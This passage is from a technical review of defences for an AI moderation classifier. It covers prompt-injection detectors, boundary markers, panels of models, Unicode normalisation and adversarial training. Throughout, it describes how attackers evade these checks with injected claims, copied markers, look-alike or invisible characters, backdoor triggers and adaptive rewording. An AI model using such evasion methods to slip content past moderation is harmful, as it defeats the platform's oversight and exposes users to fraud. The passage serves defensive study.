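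Munirathinam's phrase patterns wrongly flagged only three of the 339 inputs. A pattern that requires a whole phrase is less likely to match a harmless sentence than a detector that reacts to the word "ignore" alone. The same requirement also causes the low detection rate on attacks that avoid the listed phrases.

### Correcting the bias one token at a time

Li and Liu then trained their own detector, InjecGuard, with a procedure that looks for word shortcuts directly:

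1. They trained a small language model on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 attacks.
2. They gave the trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so each one that the detector labelled as an attack revealed a bias.
3. GPT-4o mini wrote 1,000 harmless texts from random combinations of one, two or three of the biased tokens.
4. They added these texts to the training data and trained a new detector from scratch.

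The correction raised accuracy on NotInject from 64.3% to 87.3%. Attack detection also rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%, so the detector didn't improve just by flagging less. A standard method of reducing shortcuts did almost as well on NotInject but lowered attack detection to 65.5%.

Retraining from scratch mattered, because when Li and Liu instead continued to train the biased detector on the new texts, it reached only 68.1% on NotInject. They had made the bias worse earlier by adding 435 attacks in formats such as emails and tables, which raised attack detection by nearly six points but lowered accuracy on NotInject by 11.

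The NotInject result probably overstates how well the method works. GPT-4o mini wrote both the corrective texts and the test, each time by fitting one, two or three suspicious words into harmless sentences. The word lists came from different procedures, but the detector was still trained on text very similar to the test. The method also checks tokens one at a time, so it can't find a bias towards a longer phrase or a style of writing.

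InjecGuard would still be hard to use as an automatic ban, for the same reason as the longer keyword list. In tests, it correctly classified 77.4% of attacks and 85.7% of ordinary harmless inputs. At those rates, if 100 out of 100,000 posts contained injections, it would catch about 77 of them and wrongly flag more than 14,000 other posts. Posts on a real forum might cause fewer false alarms than the test inputs.

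### Detectors in a particular setting

*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) tested detectors on inputs tailored to particular applications, in six domains that include travel, shopping and Python programming. Each attack starts with a plausible request for its domain, and GPT-4o rewrote the transition to the malicious part to avoid common trigger words. The harmless inputs combine a safe request with trigger words from NotInject. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the six domains.

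| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a detection prompt | 7–16% | 3–13% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 15–31% | 27–82% |
| Deepset | 0–1% | 17–100% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 24–100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B with a detection prompt | 58–76% | 20–63% |
| InjecGuard | 36–100% | 1–100% |
| Fmops | 100% | 0% |

GPT-4o had the best balance, but it also wrote the test material, which Kholkar and Ahuja acknowledge may have helped it. People agreed with about 90% of its classifications.

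The InjecGuard figures look suspicious. In five of the six domains, it missed at least 98% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at least 98% of the harmless inputs, so reversing its verdicts would make it nearly perfect in those domains. Fmops also did the opposite of what it did in Li and Liu's test, where it flagged almost everything. Swapped output labels in the test code would explain both results, but not InjecGuard's errors in the Python domain. Until someone repeats the test, these two rows are weak evidence against either detector.

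Kholkar and Ahuja trained detectors, called CaptureGuard, for three of the domains. These missed at most 0.2% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 2.1% of the harmless inputs, but the same procedure had generated the training and test data. On an outside collection of attacks, CaptureGuard's accuracy was 54.8%, and on NotInject it scored 79.0%, below InjecGuard's 87.3%. A forum could probably benefit from training a detector on its own kind of post, but the near-zero error rates probably wouldn't hold for attacks from elsewhere.

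A language model can also detect injections. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* prompted gpt-oss-safeguard to say whether each text contained one. This detector is also a prompted classifier, so an attacker can write instructions aimed at it too.

### Marking and learning the boundary

An operator can try to make the classifier ignore injections instead of looking for them. The simplest way is to put markers around the post and tell the model that everything between them is material to judge. Munirathinam describes a version called spotlighting, which marks or transforms the untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from trusted instructions.

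Markers require no training and add almost no computation. A seller who knew the closing marker could copy it into the post, so the forum has to remove such copies or choose an unpredictable marker for each request. Even then, the markers work only to the extent that the model has learned to follow them. The prompt's layout can also matter a great deal. Al Masoud and colleagues report that, in one study, changing only the judge's prompt template shifted its robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A forum should therefore test the exact prompt it plans to use and retest it after each change to the policy's layout.

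StruQ and SecAlign go further and train the model to ignore instructions that appear in the data. StruQ reserves special tokens to separate instructions from data, and removes those tokens from anything a user supplies. It then trains the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign uses pairs of answers, one that follows the operator's instruction and one that follows the inserted instruction, and trains the model to produce the first rather than the second. Both are forms of adversarial training, and later systems build on the same approach.

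This addresses the cause more directly than a phrase scanner does, because the model learns to decide whether to follow an order based on where it appears. But this behavior is learned, so an order unlike those in training may still affect the model.

Moderation also differs from many of the tasks for which people want to separate instructions from data. When a model is summarising an email, an inserted order to write a poem is clearly unrelated to the task. In moderation, an inserted statement that the post has already passed review concerns the question the classifier has to answer. And because the classifier must use the post as evidence, no boundary between instructions and data can protect it from a false claim that the £60 is a joke.

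### Restricting the output

A forum can discard any model output other than "allow" or "ban". This prevents an injected instruction from making the system publish a message or reveal its policy. It does little against the ticket seller, who wants one of the two permitted answers.

The forum could also hide the names of those answers. In *Semantics as a Shield*, Li and Shan (2025) replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" in a film-review classifier with other pairs, such as "good" and "bad" or "cat" and "dog". Worked examples in the prompt taught the model the new labels, and the software translated its answers back to the original ones. The inserted instruction always told the model to give the wrong answer under its original name.

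Li and Shan tested eight pairs of labels with nine model configurations on 200 reviews. On average, labels with a related meaning beat the unrelated ones in all nine configurations, but they beat the original labels in only three. At least one new pair improved on the original labels in seven configurations, but Li and Shan identified the best pairs after seeing the results, and a forum would have to choose its labels in advance. An attacker could also describe the desired outcome without naming a label, which they didn't test.

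Another option is to keep the two labels but send low-confidence verdicts to a moderator. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* reports that scores often differ between normal and manipulated verdicts, but not dependably enough to stop the attacks. In the main tests on news articles, the providers' own content filters rejected at most 13 of 3,200 requests per system, counting requests with and without attacks. Such filters screen for harmful material, which a news story with a false category label does not contain.

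### Panels of models

A forum can also ask several models for a verdict and take a majority vote. Maloyan compared such panels with three kinds of filter, using the text from the automated search that had succeeded against Gemma 3 4B in 73.8% of cases.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Filter for unusual text | 58.4% |
| Filter for instructions | 63.7% |
| Content moderation filter | 67.5% |
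| All three filters | 42.1% |
| Panel of 3 models | 39.4% |
| Panel of 5 models | 26.8% |
| Panel of 7 models | 19.3% |

Voting helps if most members resist the attack and their errors are independent. If each of seven models had an independent 30% chance of failing, a majority would fail 12.6% of the time. If each had a 70% chance, a majority would fail 87.4% of the time, making the panel worse than any one of its members. Three of Maloyan's five judges failed more than half the time under the automated search, so voting by itself doesn't explain the improvement. Maloyan attributes it to differences between model families, because text that manipulates one model may not work on another.

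Those differences are limited. Attacks developed against one open model worked on another 50.5% to 62.6% of the time, and preliminary tests of panels from a single family showed much smaller gains. An attacker who could submit posts to the whole panel might also adjust them until a majority of the models misclassified them. Seven models need several times the computation of one, so a forum might use the panel only for posts scored near the threshold. But a successful injection can move a post's score far from the threshold, in which case the panel would not check it.

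Maloyan's design sends a case to a person when too few models on the panel agree, which would catch some attacks that win the vote narrowly. It wouldn't catch a false claim that misleads every model. If the seller writes that the £60 is a joke, that may mislead all seven models and the moderator too.

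## Input normalisation and what it can undo

Some disguises change only the characters in a post. A seller can write "tickets" with a letter from another alphabet, or with an invisible character in the middle, and buyers will still read "tickets". A forum can reverse many of these changes by converting each post to a standard form before classifying it.

### Two requirements

A normaliser n takes a text and returns a text. The classifier scores n(x) instead of x, so the forum bans a post if s(n(x)) ≥ t. A perfect normaliser would meet two requirements:

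1. If x′ is a disguised version of x, then n(x′) = n(x).
2. If x and x′ have different correct labels, then n(x′) ≠ n(x).

A normaliser should merge disguised versions of the same text without merging texts that should stay apart. A procedure that changes nothing leaves every disguise in place, while one that turns every post into a blank page merges all posts. Real normalisers fall in between, and each step that merges more disguises may also merge texts that should stay apart.

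When the first requirement holds, the classifier receives the same input for the disguised offer as for the plain one, so it gives both the same score, apart from any randomness in the model. But if the classifier misses the plain offer, it will miss the disguised one too.

### Same character or same shape

Unicode, the standard used for nearly all text on the web, gives each character a number called a code point. Software receives these numbers rather than the shapes readers see, and the same shape can be encoded in more than one way. For example, é can be a single code point or the code point for e followed by one for the accent.

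*Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) explains the two kinds of equivalence that Unicode defines. Canonically equivalent characters should always look and behave the same, like the two versions of é. Compatibility-equivalent characters share an abstract meaning but look different, like 5 and a superscript ⁵. The Unicode Consortium defines four normalisation forms based on these relations.

| Form | What it does | é | The joined letters ﬁ | 2⁵ |
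|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | Splits canonical equivalents | Two code points | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| NFC | Splits them, then recombines | One code point | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| NFKD | Splits compatibility equivalents too | Two code points | f and i | 25 |
| NFKC | Splits both kinds, then recombines | One code point | f and i | 25 |

The last column shows why some specialists call the compatibility forms destructive. They turn 2⁵, which is 32, into 25. Di Cristofaro uses NFKC anyway and recommends storing the original text alongside the result. A forum can likewise score the normalised copy and publish the original.

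None of the four Unicode normalisation forms turns a Cyrillic с into a Latin c. Unicode's equivalences cover only versions of the same character. A wide or superscript c is still a c, but the Cyrillic с is a different letter, the Russian s, that looks the same. If NFKC merged the two, it would corrupt ordinary Russian text.

Reversing such substitutions therefore requires a separate table of look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) covers ways to detect this kind of confusion and comes with a table that maps about 6,565 characters. The table is meant for detection rather than normalisation, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. A website can use it to convert a new username and an existing one into "skeletons", and reject the new name if the skeletons match. MetaCPAN's *Unicode::Security*, the documentation for software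 that does this, describes the skeleton as an intermediate form not meant for display. If a skeleton contains an l where the username had a capital I, the comparison still works because the software converts both names in the same way, but a classifier would read that l as part of a word.

### Repairing the word "tickets"

| Disguise | Step that restores "tickets" | What the step can damage |
|---|---|---|
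| Wide letters from East Asian typesetting | Compatibility normalisation | 2⁵ becomes 25 |
| An accent on the i | Splitting off accents and deleting them | "Résumé" becomes "resume" |
| A Cyrillic с for the c | Look-alike table | Russian words become a mixture of alphabets |
| An invisible character after the k | Deleting invisible characters | Some emoji fall apart |
| Spaces between all the letters | Joining runs of single letters | "Seats A B C" becomes "Seats ABC" |
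| Four k's in a row | Shortening repeated letters | "Good" becomes "god" if only one letter stays |
| A 1 for the i | Replacing digits with letters | Seat "F1" becomes "Fi" |

Removing invisible characters can damage emoji, because many of them are sequences held together by an invisible joiner. As Di Cristofaro explains, the face with spiral eyes consists of a face with crossed-out eyes, a joiner and a dizziness symbol. Without the joiner, a classifier receives two separate emoji.

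Repairing spacing, repeated letters and digits used as letters involves guesswork. A 1 can stand for an i or an l, and the program has to choose based on the rest of the word. Spelling correction involves even more guesswork. It can turn "tikets" into "tickets", but it may also turn an unfamiliar band's name into an ordinary word.

The order of the steps matters too. The Cyrillic letter ї has two dots. If the table lists only the one-dot version, і, and the program applies the table before deleting accents, ї becomes a Cyrillic і that remains in the finished text. Repeating the whole sequence until the text stops changing avoids this.

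### Invisible characters and false accusations

Two of the most detailed recent tests of normalisation concern AI-text detectors, which judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine of these detectors on two collections of English texts. They made the same alterations to human-written and machine-written texts, whereas most earlier tests altered only the machine-written ones. They kept each detector's threshold at the level where it flagged 1% of unaltered human texts.

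One detector scores a text by its average log-likelihood, which measures how predictable the text is to a language model. After invisible characters were inserted, this detector flagged 98.5% of the human texts as machine-written. A likely reason is that a repeated invisible character is very predictable, and the detector classifies predictable text as machine-written.

When Shill and Nandi added invisible characters to both the human and machine texts, the detector's chance of ranking a random machine text above a random human one fell from 75% to 58%, not much better than guessing. When they altered only the machine texts, it rose to almost 100%, so that test alone would have made the characters seem to help the detector.

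They then removed invisible characters from the texts, replaced look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC. This cleaning lowered the detector's rate of false accusations from 0.985 to 0.010, the same as on unaltered text. It restored 97% of the documents exactly, and the rest differed only because NFKC also changed characters in the originals.

Members of the ticket forum would need the same protection, because anyone can copy invisible characters from a web page without knowing it.

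### Why the fuller table did worse

Shill and Nandi also tried Unicode's full look-alike list, which has 1,861 entries that map to basic Latin letters and other plain keyboard characters. Four of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more unaltered human texts as machine-written with this list, while none did with the 47-pair table. The two restored detection of machine texts containing look-alike letters about equally well, to 80–105% of its original level with the full list and 86–104% with the small table.

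The full list changed 15% of the unaltered documents in one collection, while the small table changed 3%. For example, the full list wrongly turned a look-alike capital I into a lowercase l, which is harmless in a skeleton but misspells a word.

The small table has a gap of its own. It lacks the Cyrillic version of capital I, so only 31% of the documents with look-alikes came back exactly as they were. The errors were minor, since the cleaned texts had a similarity of 0.988 to the originals, measured by their three-character sequences. (The paper also reports that the small table removes only 61.8% of the substituted characters, against 98.0% for the full list. That is hard to reconcile with a similarity of 0.988, so the two figures may count different things.)

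A forum should therefore choose a table that suits its members' languages. An English-language forum could start with a few dozen Cyrillic and Greek letters. If some members write in Russian, it could apply the table only to words that mix alphabets, leaving ordinary Russian words intact.

### Cleaning new posts but not the training data

In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained AI-text detectors on about 1.5 million texts, with and without normalising the training data. They then tested each detector on 672,000 new texts, many of them altered, with and without normalising those texts first. The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts that each detector caught when the threshold allowed 1% of human-written texts to be wrongly flagged.

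| | New texts as written | New texts normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Training data as written | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Training data normalised | 79.5% | 94.5% |

Normalising new texts helped whether or not the training data had been normalised. Normalising the training data did harm, both with normalised new texts and with unnormalised ones. Mady and colleagues repeated the comparison with detectors that also used handcrafted features and found effects in the same direction.

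Normalisation did harm because it removed altered texts from the training data. Much of that data came from RAID, a collection that holds each text in its original form and in several altered forms. Normalisation turned three kinds of altered text back into copies of the original, and the software then deleted the copies as duplicates. This removed 35.4% of the texts in a sample of 1,892. The detector was therefore trained without these alterations and failed when they appeared in the test.

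That explanation accounts for the low figure of 79.5% better than for the gap between 94.5% and 96.6%. Normalising the new texts too removes most of those alterations before they reach the detector. The remaining gap could be due to fewer training texts or to chance. Each figure comes from a single training run, and three runs of one configuration with different random seeds differed by up to 10.7 points on the same measure.

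Nearly all the benefit of normalisation came from two of the twelve kinds of text in the test, those with look-alike letters and those with invisible characters. Without normalisation, the detector caught 85.8% of the first kind and 73.8% of the second. Normalising only the training data lowered these rates to 11.1% and 1.1%. Normalising the new texts as well raised both to 97.0%, the same rate as for unaltered texts.

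For paraphrased texts, by contrast, normalisation made little difference, and detection ranged from about 76% to 90% across the detectors. On two other English collections without such character tricks, normalising the new texts left measured performance unchanged to four decimal places. Adding this step would probably do little harm on an English-language forum, but the study didn't test other languages.

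### Six disguises in Polish

In the third study, which concerns moderation directly, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026, *Baszta*) trained a small Polish classifier to label texts in five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and counted how many of the classifier's predictions changed, with and without normalisation.

| Alteration | Predictions changed without normalisation | With normalisation |
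|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0% |
| Digits for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Spaces between letters | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing Polish accents | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several alterations together | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The look-alike table reversed every substitution that had affected a prediction. The repairs to spacing, repeated letters and digits rely on guesses rather than table lookups, and they left some errors. Górski and colleagues chose not to restore missing accents because a program can't always tell which letters originally had them.

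These percentages are the share of predictions that changed, not label flip rates. The classifier makes five predictions per prompt, or 2,600 in all, so 5.5% is about 143 changed predictions. These could have affected anywhere from about 5.5% of the prompts, if all five predictions changed for each affected prompt, to more than a quarter, if each change came from a different prompt.

Górski and colleagues call the test "a partly closed loop". Their normaliser reverses alterations they made themselves, and they had also trained the classifier on three of the six kinds. Someone who studied the normaliser could look for a character missing from its table. All 520 prompts were harmful, so the test can't show how often the repairs cause the classifier to flag a harmless text.

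The AI-text studies fill part of this gap. If cleaning restores a text exactly, any content classifier will treat it like the original, so the high restoration rates also apply to moderation. The false-accusation rates don't apply, because they depend on how an AI-text detector handles strange characters, and the same characters might instead cause a content classifier to allow a banned post.

### Why there is no table for rewording

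A look-alike table works because the number of characters is limited and each entry has the same replacement in nearly every context. There is no such limit on the ways to word a message, and the right replacement for a phrase depends on its context. In the seller's post, "a spare pair" means two tickets, but in a post about gloves it doesn't. A table that replaced the sellers' code word "umbrellas" with "tickets" would also turn posts about real umbrellas into posts about tickets.

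A program that normalised meaning would have to rewrite every offer of a ticket as the same standard sentence, while leaving jokes, questions and quotations unchanged. To do that, it would have to distinguish offers from other text, which is the classifier's task.

Character cleaning does little against synonym replacement. Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in each text with synonyms, which reduced the share of machine-written texts caught by Binoculars, one of the better detectors, from 74% to 30%. Cleaning restored none of the documents, and their similarity to the originals stayed at 0.69.

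A content classifier might not suffer such a large drop. Binoculars relies on how probable each word is, and a rarer synonym changes that probability. A classifier that has learned what a ticket offer is may still recognise one when some of its words are replaced with synonyms.

### Rewriting posts with a language model

A forum could use a language model to paraphrase each post into ordinary language, and then classify the paraphrase. This might remove unusual wording that the classifier handles badly. But language models also change tone when they paraphrase, so the classifier could miss posts that violate a policy because of their tone.

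Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, collected 23,347 web sentences containing expressions from dictionaries of slang and slurs. They asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each sentence three times, without telling it to soften the language. It openly refused only 232 of the roughly 70,000 requests. Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases as polite, informal, derogatory or taboo, without knowing which were paraphrases.

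After paraphrasing, 15.6% of the taboo sentences were still taboo and 51.6% had become informal. Of the derogatory sentences, 58.9% had become informal or polite. Inconsistent rating could explain some individual changes, but it should move about as many sentences up the scale as down, and a statistical test ruled out that symmetry.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and other models may preserve tone better. The ratings also measure how offensive a sentence is, not whether it breaks a particular policy. Still, paraphrasing poses a clear risk to an insult filter. If the paraphrase of "Only an idiot would pay £60 for row F" left out the word "idiot", the classifier would correctly label the paraphrase as not insulting and let the original insult through.

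Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, found that paraphrasing before classification recovered few altered hate-speech cases.

Rewriting also made AI-text detection worse, for a different reason. Shill and Nandi generated five paraphrases of each of 100 human and 100 machine texts and scored the paraphrases instead of the originals. One detector's chance of ranking a machine text above a human one fell from 95% to 81%, because the paraphrases took on the paraphrasing model's style. This matters less in moderation, where the classifier is supposed to judge what a post says rather than who wrote it.

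To limit the damage, a forum could score both the original and the paraphrase and ban the post if either score reaches the threshold. It would catch everything it catches now, plus any violation that is clearer in the paraphrase. It would also have the paraphrase's false alarms as well as its existing ones, and pay for a language model to rewrite every post. An insult would still get through if its original wording fooled the classifier and the paraphrase removed the offence.

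### Normalisation against injection

Most injected instructions pass through character cleaning unchanged, because plain English text is already in standard form. Cleaning does delete an instruction written entirely in invisible characters. It can also help a phrase scanner that runs afterwards find an instruction written with disguised letters. However, it also makes that instruction easier for the classifier to read, and so perhaps to follow. Górski and colleagues state that they make no claim about text that tries to override a model's instructions.

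A forum that puts markers around each post has to normalise the post before it removes copies of the marker. If it removes them first, a copy written in look-alike letters can survive and then become a genuine marker during normalisation.

Rewriting the post with a language model may remove an injected instruction, but the rewriting model receives the same untrusted text and can follow the instruction itself. A faithful rewrite would also preserve the seller's false claim that the £60 is a joke.

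### Normalisation against poisoning

Normalising new posts can disable a backdoor whose trigger is an unusual character. Suppose the poisoned training data taught the forum's classifier to allow any post containing a certain invisible character. If the normaliser deletes that character from every new post, the classifier never receives the trigger. A backdoor that responds to the word "cello" would still work, because "cello" is already in standard form.

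Normalising the training data is less reliable, even apart from the harm that Mady and colleagues found. It removes the unusual character from a poisoned example but leaves the wrong label, so the classifier may learn the same error from other features the poisoned examples share. If the trigger were "cello" with a Cyrillic с, normalisation would turn it into the ordinary word. Any text that mentions a cello could then set off the error, whereas only the attacker was likely to use the original trigger.

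## Adversarial training and how far it carries over

A forum can train its classifier on reworded offers labeled "banned", since no table can turn every reworded offer back into the original. This method, called adversarial training, works best against the kinds of alteration that the trainer included.

### The worst version of each post

Ordinary training reduces a classifier's average error on posts as their authors wrote them. Adversarial training reduces its average error on the worst altered version of each post:

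min over θ of E [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(s(x′; θ), y) ]

- θ stands for the classifier's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- x is a post, and y is its correct label.
- A(x) is the allowed set, which contains the post itself and every altered version x′ that the trainer wants the classifier to handle.
- s(x′; θ) is the score that the classifier gives the altered version.
- L is the loss, which grows as the score moves away from the correct label.
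- E is the average over the posts that the classifier will meet. In practice, the trainer averages over the training set.

The ticket offer scores 0.81 as written. Suppose the "sixty each" version scores 0.40 and the "umbrellas" version scores 0.10. A common loss for a banned post with score s is −ln s, which gives 0.21, 0.92 and 2.30. If A(x) contains only the first two versions, training tries to lower the larger of their losses, 0.92. The "umbrellas" version is not in A(x), so training does not directly reduce its loss of 2.30. That loss may still fall if the classifier learns something general about offers, but it may stay the same if the classifier learns only that "sixty" can mean "£60".

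The label y must be correct for every version in A(x). If the set for the ticket offer included "free to a good home", training would teach the classifier to treat gifts as violations. The trainer should also alter permitted posts, because otherwise the classifier may learn that odd spelling is itself a sign of a violation.

Trainers can seldom find the version of a post that maximizes the classifier's loss, because there are too many to check. A post with 20 words that can each take ten forms has 10²⁰ versions. Trainers therefore use a quick search, a sample or an approximation, and the classifier learns from whatever versions they find.

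### Four ways to alter a training example

| Alteration | The ticket offer | How the trainer finds a bad version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and words | "Tikcets" for "tickets", or "gig" for "concert" | Tries many edits and keeps those that raise the loss | Covers only small, local changes |
| Representation shift | No new text, only slightly different numbers inside the model | Calculates the direction in which the loss rises fastest | The new numbers may not match any real text |
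| Full paraphrase | "I've got a spare pair for Saturday, row F, sixty each." | Asks a language model for several | The meaning may change, or the wording may be too ordinary |
| Inserted content | The offer, with an unrelated sentence added | Adds sentences at different places | The offer itself keeps its wording |

A language model first converts text into lists of numbers. To produce a representation shift, the trainer calculates how the loss would change if each number rose or fell slightly, then moves them all in the direction that raises the loss, up to a limit ε. This takes one extra calculation instead of a search through thousands of sentences. But a seller can only type words, and there may be no wording that produces those exact numbers.

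### Search models and reward models

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether protection against one kind of alteration carries over to another. They studied three kinds of models that score texts but don't moderate them. A retriever finds passages for a search query, a reranker reads the query and each passage together and sorts the results, and a reward model scores a chatbot's answers during the chatbot's training.

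They trained each type of model in five ways, which match the rows of the table above except that characters and words are split into simple edits (such as swapped letters and repeated words) and token swaps chosen using the model's gradients. For paraphrases, they penalised any difference between the model's scores for a text and its paraphrase. A sixth version combined everything except paraphrases.

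An edit attack succeeded if it moved an irrelevant passage to first place or made a rejected answer outscore the preferred one. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good text counted as a success if it raised the text's score at all. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded after medium-strength training.

| Training | Reranker, token swaps | Reranker, inserted sentence | Reward model, token swaps | Reward model, inserted sentence |
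|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 21.1 | 95.3 | 2.33 |
| Simple edits | 95.2 | 23.0 | 88.0 | 1.79 |
| Token swaps | 88.3 | 21.8 | 68.3 | 2.04 |
| Representation shifts | 97.6 | 20.1 | 92.7 | 1.99 |
| Insertions | 100 | 0.20 | 92.0 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 98.3 | 21.1 | 94.0 | 2.23 |
| Combination | 94.5 | 0.32 | 64.7 | 0.03 |

Training the reranker on token swaps made swaps less successful, and training it on inserted sentences almost eliminated successful insertions, but neither protected it against the other attack. Some protection carried over in reward models, where training on insertions also cut the success of simple edits from 93.3% to 85.0%, more than representation shifts did.

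The combination gave the strongest protection overall, although a specialised method sometimes did better against the attack it targeted, as token-swap training did for the reranker. The combination had little effect on the models' ordinary work. The average quality score rose from 61.5 to 62.4 for rerankers and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for reward models.

Swaps succeed so often partly because the attacker gets so many attempts. The search scored 256 candidates at each step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 candidates in all. Tamber and colleagues chose this budget because a smaller one makes weak models look robust. They also counted the steps each attack took, recording a failed attack as 512. For token swaps against reward models, the combination raised the average from 94 to 272 steps. A forum member running a search that long would have to post tens of thousands of versions.

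One attack, in which a second language model proposed replacements that fitted the context, remained effective regardless of training. At medium strength, it succeeded at least 90% of the time against every model. But a passage may no longer be about the same thing after a hundred replacements, so some of these successes may not be classifier errors.

Training a chatbot with a reward model is somewhat like attacking the reward model, because training reinforces any answer that scores well for a bad reason. Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots with the ordinary and the hardened reward models, then had another language model compare their answers. In one setting, that model preferred the chatbot trained with the hardened reward model 46.1% of the time and the other chatbot 39.9% of the time, a small but statistically significant difference.

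### Why paraphrase training helped in one study and not the other

Paraphrase training did little to improve resistance here. Training retrievers harder on simple edits made them steadily more resistant to such edits, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between training strength and resistance. The correlation for paraphrase training was 0.17, and for rerankers it was −0.18.

Tamber and colleagues trained on paraphrases but tested on edits and insertions, so their results don't show whether scores became steadier across paraphrases. The results are therefore compatible with *Guarding the Meaning*, in which consistency training lowered most flip rates on reworded text. A forum worried about rewording could still benefit from paraphrase training, but it would need other training examples to deal with insertions.

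### A detector that learned from paraphrased instructions

In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) tested both paraphrases and representation shifts against attackers who reword their instructions. Their August 2026 detector, CAD, protects AI agents that read emails and web pages on a user's behalf. It deletes any sentence it classifies as a malicious instruction before the agent reads the text.

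CAD represents each sentence in two parts. The first is the embedding of the sentence alone, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning. The second is the change in the embedding of the user's request and the whole document when the sentence is removed. A small neural network then computes a score from both parts.

For adversarial training, Liu and colleagues minimised

α × (loss on altered examples) + (1 − α) × (loss on original examples)

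where α sets how much weight the altered examples get. In one variant, a language model wrote up to 21 paraphrases of each malicious instruction in advance, without using the detector to find the hardest ones. In the other, the trainer shifted the sentence's representation in the direction that most increased the loss.

Fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, succeeded 59.6% of the time against an undefended agent. CAD stopped all of them, even without adversarial training. In the adaptive attack, another language model rewrote each instruction over six rounds, using the result of each attempt as feedback, and succeeded against CAD 8.0% of the time. InjecGuard, later renamed PIGuard, also stopped every fixed attack, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it 26.7% of the time, so a test with fixed attacks alone would have rated the two detectors as equally secure.

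The next table shows the effect of adding paraphrase training. "Tasks done" is the percentage of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack, and "attacks" is the success rate of the adaptive attack. AgentDyn is a second test set with longer tasks and unfamiliar tools.

| Weight α | AgentDojo, tasks done | AgentDojo, attacks | AgentDyn, tasks done | AgentDyn, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
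| 0 | 57.6 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 8.6 |
| 0.005 | 57.1 | 6.6 | 26.7 | 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 3.8 | 26.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.05 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

A weight of 0.01 halved the attacks on AgentDojo and reduced useful work by about seven points. At 0.1, the agent completed none of the AgentDyn tasks, presumably because the detector deleted too much of the text the agent needed. The best weight also varied by subject. Extra training improved security on banking tasks with almost no loss of useful work, but on tasks involving the code-sharing site GitHub it caused a large loss and improved security little.

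The AgentDyn completion rates are noisy. Raising the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 makes CAD delete fewer sentences, which should help an agent that is not under attack, but completion fell from 36.7% to 23.3%. The rates in all three task groups are multiples of 5%, so each group probably has only 20 tasks. Some of the ten-point drop between the first two rows may therefore be chance.

Representation shifts worked nearly as well as paraphrases. At a weight of 0.01, the model completed 49.4% of tasks on AgentDojo, and 4.2% of attacks succeeded. Tamber and colleagues had much less success with shifts, perhaps because they shifted the representation of each token. CAD's trainer shifts the embedding of a whole sentence. A paraphrase should have a similar embedding to the original, so a small shift is a reasonable substitute for a change of wording.

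CAD works on whole sentences, so if a ticket seller put an instruction to the classifier in the same sentence as the offer, deleting the instruction would delete the offer too. A forum would have to give its classifier the original post as well, or the seller could hide evidence of a violation by attaching an instruction to it.

### Switching off part of the model

A trainer can also look for the part of a classifier that an attack exploits, and disable it. Furniturewala and Zubiaga tried this on attention heads, components that let a language model combine information from different words. The two small models they used, BERT and RoBERTa, have 144 heads each. They switched off one head at a time to find the two that contributed most to errors on attacked texts, then disabled both.

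They compared this with two kinds of adversarial training, one on representation shifts and one on texts in which an attack had replaced words. Jigsaw contains comments by Wikipedia users, and ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about minority groups. The table gives accuracy on attacked texts.

| Model and data | No defence | Two heads off | Representation shifts | Attacked texts added |
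|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0.0% | 66.0% | 42.7% | 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0.0% | 73.1% | 69.0% | 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 0.2% | 29.1% | 35.0% | 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 0.0% | 29.8% | 38.7% | 58.9% |

(The first column is near zero because the test used only texts on which the attack had worked. The attack had failed on about two thirds of the Jigsaw comments for RoBERTa.)

Disabling heads worked best on Jigsaw, and adding attacked texts to the training data worked best on ToxiGen. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute this to how classification is spread across the models' heads. On Jigsaw, a single head does much of the classification, so an attack can exploit it and a trainer can disable it. On ToxiGen, many heads share the work, so disabling two of them leaves most of the weakness in place. Adding attacked texts to the Jigsaw training data also lowered accuracy on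 ordinary comments, from 94.9% to 88.7% for BERT and from 94.5% to 83.6% for RoBERTa. It caused no such drop on ToxiGen.

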